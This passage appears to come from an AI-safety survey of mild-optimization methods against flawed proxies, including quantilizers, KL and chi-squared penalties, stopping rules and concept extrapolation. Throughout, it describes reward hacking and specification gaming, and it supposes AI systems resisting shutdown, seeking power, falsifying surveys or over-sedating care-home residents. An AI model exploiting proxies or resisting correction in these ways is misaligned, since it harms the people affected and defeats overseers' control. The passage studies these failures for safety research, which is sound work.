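Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected score of any selection rule that keeps this limit for all possible costs. If a rule chose some option x with probability greater than p(x)/q, a cost that fell only on x would break the limit. Every rule that keeps the limit must therefore choose each option x with probability at most p(x)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives the top-ranked options as much probability as the caps allow, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1.

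The result applies to someone who knows nothing about the hidden costs except that they are tolerable on average under the base distribution. Someone who knew more could do better. For example, a designer who had thought of sedation could forbid it.

### Odd states under a quantilizer

In the one-in-a-million example, odd states score 10 but are worth −10 to people. Suppose a quantilizer uses the same random draw of states as its base distribution, with q set to 1%. The odd states are one in a million overall and all fall in the top 1%, so they make up 1 in 10,000 of the states it chooses from. The ordinary states in the top 1% are worth about 2.7 on average, and the chance of drawing an odd one lowers this by only about 0.001. The AI that took the best of a million random states averaged −4.5.

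This calculation uses only the fact that the odd states are rare under the base distribution. Nobody has to know what they look like or why the score is wrong there. Quantilization differs in this way from most other remedies for a flawed AI variable, which require someone to find the flaw.

Quantilization also makes ordinary testing useful again. The random tests that Cross and colleagues studied can't make a maximizer safe, but they do limit the risk from a quantilizer that draws from the distribution the testers used. If A and H differ by more than α with probability below β, the quantilizer lands on such a state with probability below β/q. If developers check 10,000 random states and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 3 states in 10,000, in which case a 1% quantilizer has less than a 3% chance of landing on one. A maximizer that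 passed the same tests could land on one every time.

The protection weakens with repeated use. Over 10,000 independent draws with q at 1%, the chance of at least one odd state is 63%, compared with 1% for the same number of draws from the base distribution. The average value per draw is still about 2.7, which is a good result if an odd state spoils only one project out of 10,000, but a terrible one if a single odd state permanently harms everyone.

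Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar limit. An option can't be chosen unless it is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 100 random states therefore makes any state at most 100 times as likely, the same limit as for a 1% quantilizer, with a slightly lower average value (2.5). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n selection but subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, because reward models are often accurate only on typical ones. Unlike a quantilizer, this method needs a way to recognize unusual answers. In practice, someone can quantilize by drawing 10,000 samples, ranking them, and choosing at random among the top 100.

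### Experiments with false rewards and bad proxies

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues applied quantilization to agents that receive false rewards in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They first proved that without any assumptions about which rewards are false, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the worst agent's. Without such assumptions, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

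They then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states have false rewards and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assumed that good states are common, with at least half of the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on. Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can end up with almost no true reward. So can an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, because it has no way to learn which states have false rewards.

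Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there. Suppose the threshold is 0.968, at least 3.2% of the states pass it, and 0.1% of all states have false rewards. Then at most about 1 in 32 of the listed states has a false reward. The others have true rewards of at least 0.968, so the agent averages at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1.

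Other kinds of randomness protect less. A softmax agent chooses its actions at random but favors those with higher scores. If one action leads to a good state and a thousand others lead to a single state with a false reward, the softmax agent will nearly always end up in the second state. The quantilizing agent draws from states instead of actions, so it ends up in each state about half the time. How designers define a separate option can therefore matter as much as their choice of q.

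Everitt and colleagues tested these agents in a small grid world. One square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, one, two or four others were worth 0.9, and the remaining squares were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the false square. With four good squares, its true reward averaged 0.009, while the quantilizing agent's averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Its results also varied greatly from run to run, because they depended heavily on which square it drew.

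The version for agents that can't stay in one state has to evaluate every possible policy, and Everitt and colleagues called it unsuitable for practical use. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in a more practical setting, using recordings of people playing three games. Carey made a quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores. The proxies were deliberately bad. In one game, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player could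 score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

The systems trained to maximize the proxies parked the car on the right-hand hill, made the robot lean until it fell over, and trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better by the true measure in all three games. Compared with a network that imitated all the recordings, however, they did clearly better only in the hopping game, with q at 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from copying people, and the extra selection seems to have added little.

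### What the base distribution has to supply

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random pick is very likely safe, whereas a strong search might end up choosing only among bad apples. They then ask where a trusted distribution comes from and how to estimate its expected error.

Human behavior is the obvious source for a quantilizer's base distribution, but it is not clear which distribution to take from it. A very accurate model of one care-home manager might predict with near certainty that the manager will hire two nurses. That would leave little variation to choose from, and what remained would reflect the model's errors more than the manager's judgment. A model of managers in general would have more variation, but it would also include the behavior of bad managers.

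The limit is a multiple of the harm expected under the base distribution, so bad managers in that distribution matter. Suppose 5% of managers falsify their residents' happiness surveys and get the highest scores. A quantilizer with q at 5% would falsify the surveys every time. The limit allows this, since 20 times 5% is 100%. A quantilizer would have the same weakness with Wahi's second proxy, which overrated the most common answer. With any q up to 50%, it would always give the most common answer, even though that answer was worth nothing.

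The limit is also of little use for harms that are both rare and enormous. Suppose the base distribution has a one in 10^15 chance per decision of an action that kills 8 billion people. A 1% quantilizer could raise the expected deaths to 0.0008 per decision. If the chance is one in 10^9, the figure could be 800. A learned model of human behavior gives at least a tiny probability to almost every action, and data from ordinary decisions can hardly show which of these two probabilities is right.

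Even a base distribution that does no harm on balance can be a poor starting point. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a policymaker's decisions saves a million lives and another 1 in 1,000 causes a million deaths, so the two effects cancel out. A 1% quantilizer could raise the expected deaths per decision from 1,000 to 100,000 and keep none of the benefit, because quantilization limits how much expected harm can grow but doesn't guarantee any benefits that the score leaves out. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

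Carey showed when this problem removes the case for quantilizing. If the part of the goal that the score omits can make an outcome much worse than its score indicates but not much better, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If that part can make an outcome much better but only somewhat worse, either maximizing the score or imitating people has a better guarantee. If it can do both without limit, only pure imitation guarantees anything. A powerful AI's decisions could easily fall into the last case, though a narrow task such as sorting mail probably would not.

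Quantilizers can also fail over long sequences of actions. Suppose a trader takes a large gamble on 10% of days, independently, and the firm collapses only if the trader takes it 30 days in a row. Under the base distribution, the probability of such a run is 10^−30. But a quantilizer that chooses each day from the top 10% of actions, using a score that favors the gamble, takes it every day. Each day's choice stays within the quantilizer's limit, but together the choices cause the collapse.

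Designers could restore the guarantee by having the quantilizer choose a whole month's plan at once, which would raise the probability of the disastrous run to at most 10^−29. But this would give up most of the performance, because a month from the top 10% of months is only slightly better than an ordinary month, whereas 30 separate choices from the top 10% would produce an extraordinary one.

A safe quantilizer is also limited in what it can achieve. With q at 1%, it is at most 100 times as likely as a person to take any given action, which amounts to less than 7 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. That could be enough to run a care home well, but not to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, because a person's chance of writing a correct proof in one attempt is negligible and would remain so if multiplied by 100. Developers who wanted such results would need a base distribution that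 was already superhuman, which they would have much less reason to trust.

### Turning down q

Demski and Garrabrant's sharpest criticism concerns the choice of q. Lowering it works like turning a dial that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The one-in-a-million example behaves this way:

| q | Chance of an odd state per draw | Average human value |
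|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.35 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3.82 |
| 0.001% | 10% | 3.05 |
| 0.0001% | 100% | −10.00 |

A developer who made 100 draws at each setting would most likely see steady improvement from q = 10% down to 0.1%, where the chance of drawing at least one odd state is still about 10%. A company under competitive pressure would have a reason to keep lowering q, but at the next setting, 0.01%, that chance is 63%.

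There are theoretical reasons to expect a useful middle setting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent which maximizes a proxy will do worse than the present level of performance, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves what it calls "Goldilocks' Law", that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can beat the present level using a proxy that carries only a modest amount. Developers would still have to find the right setting, however. Cross and colleagues also favor designs such as quantilizers, partly because people might find them easier to correct than a maximizer, which could try to get around the correction.

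Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to use quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. This is an old objection to any AI that aims only for good-enough results, since building a maximizer is an effective way to get them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom build a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. That works for a base distribution modeled on care-home managers, but less well for one modeled on software engineers, who routinely set up automated searches for the highest score. If 2% of an engineer's solutions were such searches and they scored best, a 1% quantilizer would choose one every time.

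Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examine decision rules that designers can point at many different goals. If an AI can reach more outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, such a rule will make it stay on for most goals. Both works include quantilizers among these rules, so the tendency doesn't depend on strict maximization.

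The formal treatment gives every outcome the same base probability, which affects how worrying the result is. Suppose an AI can reach ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to stay on. A maximizer stays on for 90% of the possible rankings of the outcomes, and so does a 10% quantilizer with equal base probabilities, because its top 10% is the single best outcome. But choosing an outcome at random would also keep the AI on 90% of the time. If the base distribution instead came from an operator who allows a shutdown 999 times out of 1,000, a 10% quantilizer could resist at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal. The protection against power-seeking therefore comes from using a base distribution in which power-seeking is rare, not from the randomness alone, and it holds as long as the AI keeps using that distribution.

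### Aiming for a level instead of a maximum

Other designs replace the maximum with a target. The social scientist Herbert Simon used *satisficing* for behavior that aims at an acceptable level, and MIRI presents quantilization as one way to make the idea precise. Recent models of satisficing mostly concern simple repeated choices, such as which of several slot machines to play. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an agent that explores until it finds an action above its aspiration level.

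*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyzes the rule behind such agents. To value an action, the agent subtracts the target from the action's average reward and multiplies the result by the action's share of past trials. Suppose the agent has tried one action 80 times, averaging 0.7, and another 20 times, averaging 0.8. With a target of 0.6, the first action is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the second 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agent stays with the first, although the second has the higher average reward. With a target of 0.9, the values are −0.16 and −0.02, so it switches to the second. The more it tries the second, the lower that action's value falls, and the agent eventually switches back. If the target is out of reach, the agent never settles on one action.

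The same could be dangerous for an AI with a vast range of options. If its happiness target were slightly above anything ordinary life can supply, it would have a reason to keep trying unfamiliar states. Even a reachable target doesn't rule out extreme methods. An AI that has to produce exactly 100 paperclips might want to stop people from switching it off before it finishes, because that would be the surest way to hit the target.

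*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes *aspiration-based agents*, which handle several measures at once. The designers specify a set of acceptable totals, such as a happiness score of 0.75 to 0.85 and spending between two limits. The agent uses a model of its environment to plan so that the expected totals fall inside this set. Many plans usually qualify, and the agent chooses among them by performance and safety criteria. The designers build the trade-offs between measures into the target set, whereas a quantilizer needs a single score that combines them.

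Only the expected totals have to fall inside the set, so a plan can qualify without ever producing an acceptable result. For example, if the target is a happiness score of 0.8, a plan with an 80% chance of scoring 1 and a 20% chance of scoring 0 meets it on average. The safety criteria have to exclude such gambles, so the approach depends heavily on how well designers can write those criteria.

In a variant of the one-in-a-million example, the odd states' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the AI draws at random among states with a score close to its target. If the target is 3, about 1 in 44,000 of those states is odd. If it is 5, about 6% are, and if it is 6, about 94% are, because ordinary states almost never score that high. A modest target, like a large q, works well here because it keeps the AI where ordinary states far outnumber odd ones. The draw also has to be random,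 because an AI that used another score to choose among the states near its target would be optimizing again, and that score might have odd states of its own.

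## Staying near familiar states

An AI that aims for a modest target, or picks at random from a large top fraction of its options, stays near familiar states because it searches less hard. Designers can also let the AI search hard but penalize it for moving away from states where people have checked its concepts. This requires a measure of distance, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

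### The KL penalty

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it for its KL divergence from the original model. If Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives an answer x, and P(x) is the probability after training, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Training then maximizes

E[U] − β × KL(P‖Q),

where U is the reward model's score and β sets the price of distance. The best solution is Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer with k = 1/β, which makes P(x) proportional to

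Q(x) × e^(U(x)/β).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that if two outputs were equally likely at the start, their relative likelihood afterwards depends only on their scores. With β at 0.5, an output that scores one point higher becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other, even if people think it is worse.

In the one-in-a-million example, where odd states score 10 and are worth −10, the formula gives these results:

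| β | KL divergence | Share of odd states | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.013% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 11% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 98.5% | −9.8 |

With β at 1, the AI has hardly moved as measured by KL divergence, yet it chooses odd states about 13,000 times as often as before. A 1% quantilizer moves much farther, with a KL divergence of 4.6, but it makes no state more than 100 times as likely and averages 2.66. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each state's probability changes, so it allows a huge increase for a rare state as long as the state remains fairly rare.

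### Large scores at almost no cost

The problem gets worse if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose that, under the original model, an answer scores above any number x greater than 1 with probability 1/x³, so the average score is 1.5. If the model changes so that one answer in 1,000 scores above 10,000, the average rises to 16.5, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.02. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average is again 16.5, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so if the extra score is pure error, people are no better off.

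Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed score, some version of the model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily small. If the true value has a light tail, its average must stay close to the original model's as the KL divergence shrinks. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

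These theorems show that such models exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought the score and the distance would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They were more worried about a fixed cap on distance. A model at its cap can raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, while making its other answers worse to stay within the cap.

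Their search for extreme scores in a real reward model, Starling 7B, found little to exploit. A model that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 from the original model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The penalty worked well against that text because the original model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But financial returns do have heavy tails, and a stock-trading AI with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

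Later work found that optimization itself had produced heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a model to attack a reward model by choosing tokens directly. Under a KL penalty, the reward kept rising while a separate "gold" score rose and then fell. Under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly penalizes making rare outputs much more common, the gold score was considerably steadier, typically rising and then leveling off.

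### Actions and the states they lead to

A chatbot is usually done after one answer, but an agent that acts repeatedly can go wrong even when each step is close to ordinary behavior, like the trader who gambled every day. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a program that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patients' health. A program that gives slightly less insulin at each moment takes almost the same actions as the original, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

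Laidlaw and colleagues therefore base distance on the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a program reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old frequency, while χ² averages the ratio minus 1, so a state that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as 999 instead of 6.9.

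They proved a lower bound on the change in true reward. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r under the original program, and one measures gains in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The one-in-a-million example shows how well this can work. The correlation is about 0.9998, so √(1 − r²) is 0.02. An AI that always picks an odd state gains 10 in score, but its χ² is about a million. The bound is therefore 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10, which equals the actual result. For the 1% quantilizer, χ² is 99 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least about 2.47, close to the actual 2.66.

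Estimating r is difficult. A random sample would most likely miss the odd states, as before, so the measured correlation would be perfect and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

In experiments, a penalty on states and actions together (their "occupancy") did better than a penalty on actions alone. In the insulin task, where scores are in thousands and closer to zero is better, the original program scored −72.6 and an unrestricted optimizer scored −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the original program, while a χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. A program trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing occupancy.

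### Staying close to a model of a person

Penalties like these need a trusted starting point. People can't write down exactly how they would behave, so developers train a model to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the imitator may not keep an AI close to the people being imitated. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. By KL divergence, the person and an AI that takes the action 1% of the time are both very close to the imitator, but the AI's divergence from the person is infinite.

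The gap matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how people act and gives simpler theories more weight. Any theory that fits people's record has a rival that fits it equally well but predicts reward-seeking after some event that has never happened. If the rival takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the original theory's weight. An AI can then wait for the event and switch to reward-seeking with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly 14 nats. More data about people barely helps, because there are always fairly simple events that haven't happened yet.

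The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a real language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They gave the teacher a total KL allowance for each conversation. With an allowance of 20, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up most of the allowance. After that, the original model would predict more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better 89% of the time.

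An allowance of 10 also produced many silences, though fewer. A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to something that happens about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. At an allowance of 20, silence was more frequent in longer conversations. A small KL divergence per word can therefore add up to a complete change in behavior, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total. They acknowledge that a silent teacher is not a catastrophe and that current systems are too weak to show the failure in their theorem.

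Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible theories of the person and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. An action with chances of 30%, 25% and 0% under three theories gets 0%. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the AI asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true theory is among those it keeps, staying within a given distance of this imitator guarantees staying at least that close to the person. The need for help falls toward zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to substitute a handful of trained models where a mistake could be catastrophic.

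### Stopping before the turn

Another approach is to stop optimizing while the proxy is still reliable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall of true reward with geometry. It represents each way of behaving as a point, based on how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. But when the optimization path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

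The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate, which is half the steepest rate when θ is 30 degrees. Up to that point, the true reward can't have started falling, whichever reward function within θ of the proxy is the true one.

Karwowski and colleagues tried this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. It stops optimization as soon as reward would fall under a single possible reward function, even if it would keep rising under nearly all the others.

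The guarantee fails if θ is too small, and in the worst case the result is as bad as unlimited optimization. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation, the angle θ is hard to estimate because it depends on states that ordinary behavior never reaches.

### Drawing concepts narrowly

A designer can instead make the concept itself conservative. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, which explains an idea of Yudkowsky's, starts with a guessing game. Someone has a rule in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" is a simple answer, but it includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and includes much less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes the least, but it isn't simple and can't be used to find new examples. A conservative learner looks for a rule that is simple and includes as little as possible.

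In the practical version, developers ask an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat. They could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, labeled as bad, but they would also have to think of ricin, radioactive iodine and every other hazard. A conservative concept might exclude all of these because the good examples contained none of them. The concept has to describe the burrito rather than a picture of it, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

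The same caution can apply to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a machine to assemble one from molecules. If an unusual step seemed much better, the AI could flag it and ask. Arbital describes this as only a partial safeguard. A conservative AI that wanted smiles might want only the smiles of real people feeling pleasure, but it might still give those people heroin, an existing drug with a familiar effect. A strongly optimizing AI would also look for loopholes in the definition of "conservative".

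One commenter suggested that this amounts to training a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. But "odd numbers" has no false positives among the seven examples, so the penalty would not favor the narrower rule. Christiano (2016) raised a more serious objection. He felt hopeless about the plan if developers are relying on the AI to extend its examples as people would. If they have a procedure that can identify a real burrito given enough time, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" already has a reason to use it, so developers don't need to add conservatism. The objection seems right about burritos, which someone can test in a laboratory, but nobody has such a procedure for happiness in an extreme state.

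### Asking which concept people meant

Armstrong's answer to model splintering is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept past the point where its features separate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compared this to what physicists did with energy. The concept after relativity isn't exactly the same as the one before, but the two are clearly continuous.

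*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, that uses pictures of faces with a word printed across them. In the labeled pictures, every smiling face is marked "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face "SAD", so a program could learn to read faces or to read words. It also receives unlabeled pictures, some of which show a smile with "SAD" or a frown with "HAPPY". The program has to produce both classifiers and then ask a person which one was intended. Either classifier could be the right one, since the developers might have wanted a program that reads text.

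Aligned AI's method got 92.5% right when only 10% of the unlabeled pictures had conflicting features, though mostly random behavior can get 75%. A commenter objected that the task amounts to sorting pictures into four groups, which gives little evidence about unfamiliar situations. That description is fair, because the unlabeled data already included the conflicting pictures.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. When the coin was moved, an ordinary agent reached it in 59.1% of levels, barely more than the 55.5% for a program that always went right. The new agent explored 50 altered levels without reward, formed two hypotheses about its goal and showed a person an image typical of each. After the person chose one, it practiced on the altered levels and got the coin 71.7% of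 the time. Another agent received no answer and pursued the average of the two goals, which is a simple form of acting under moral uncertainty. It got the coin 65.4% of the time.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later described the method in detail. Two classifiers learn the same labeled examples and are then trained to disagree confidently on the unlabeled examples where they already differ most. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the species, the method got 70.9% right on the hardest group, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. On a simulated diamond vault where an agent sometimes faked the sensor readings, it came within one percentage point of the best existing method, without using the readings from the suspect cases.

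The method depends on a guess about how often the concepts disagree, and the two classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* shows that this family of methods is very sensitive to the mix of unlabeled data. For extreme states, the main obstacle is that no unlabeled data exist until somebody creates those states. The company Aligned AI hopes eventually to detect a conflict from a single image, or even from an image the AI only predicts. An AI that could detect conflicts in predicted images might ask about Soares's guarded cells before building any.

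### What caution costs

Methods that penalize distance from familiar states can penalize good outcomes as much as disasters, because they measure only how far a state is from what people know. No one alive in 1960 had lived in a world without smallpox, so any such penalty would have counted against eradicating it. It would also have counted against the first public schools.

Staying near familiar states can reduce performance, and Laidlaw and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much. In the insulin task and a traffic simulation, the best penalized programs achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in a simulated pandemic they achieved only about 21%. Cohen and colleagues say their approach could limit superhuman intelligence, and they expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

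A common compromise is to move in small steps and measure each one from the last, but small distances add up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that resetting the KL penalty's starting point k times should give the same result as one run with a penalty of β/k. In the one-in-a-million example, four rounds at β = 2, the safest row of the table, give the same result as one run at β = 0.5, where 98.5% of choices are odd. In real training, however, resets gave a higher true reward than a single run. The paper attributes this to the way training proceeds, so the simple calculation may be too pessimistic for current models.

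A care home's AI could drift in the same way by raising sedative doses 5% a month. Each month would look like the one before, but after four years the doses would be about ten times as high. Comparing the current doses with the original ones would catch this. But an AI that always had to stay near a fixed starting point couldn't go along with changes people wanted, and the starting point would go out of date as the world changed for other reasons.

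People could instead check each stage before allowing the next, and move the starting point only if the AI's judgments still matched theirs. Each approved stage would then become a familiar state. But this works badly if the changes also affect the people doing the checking. For example, heavily sedated residents may not complain.
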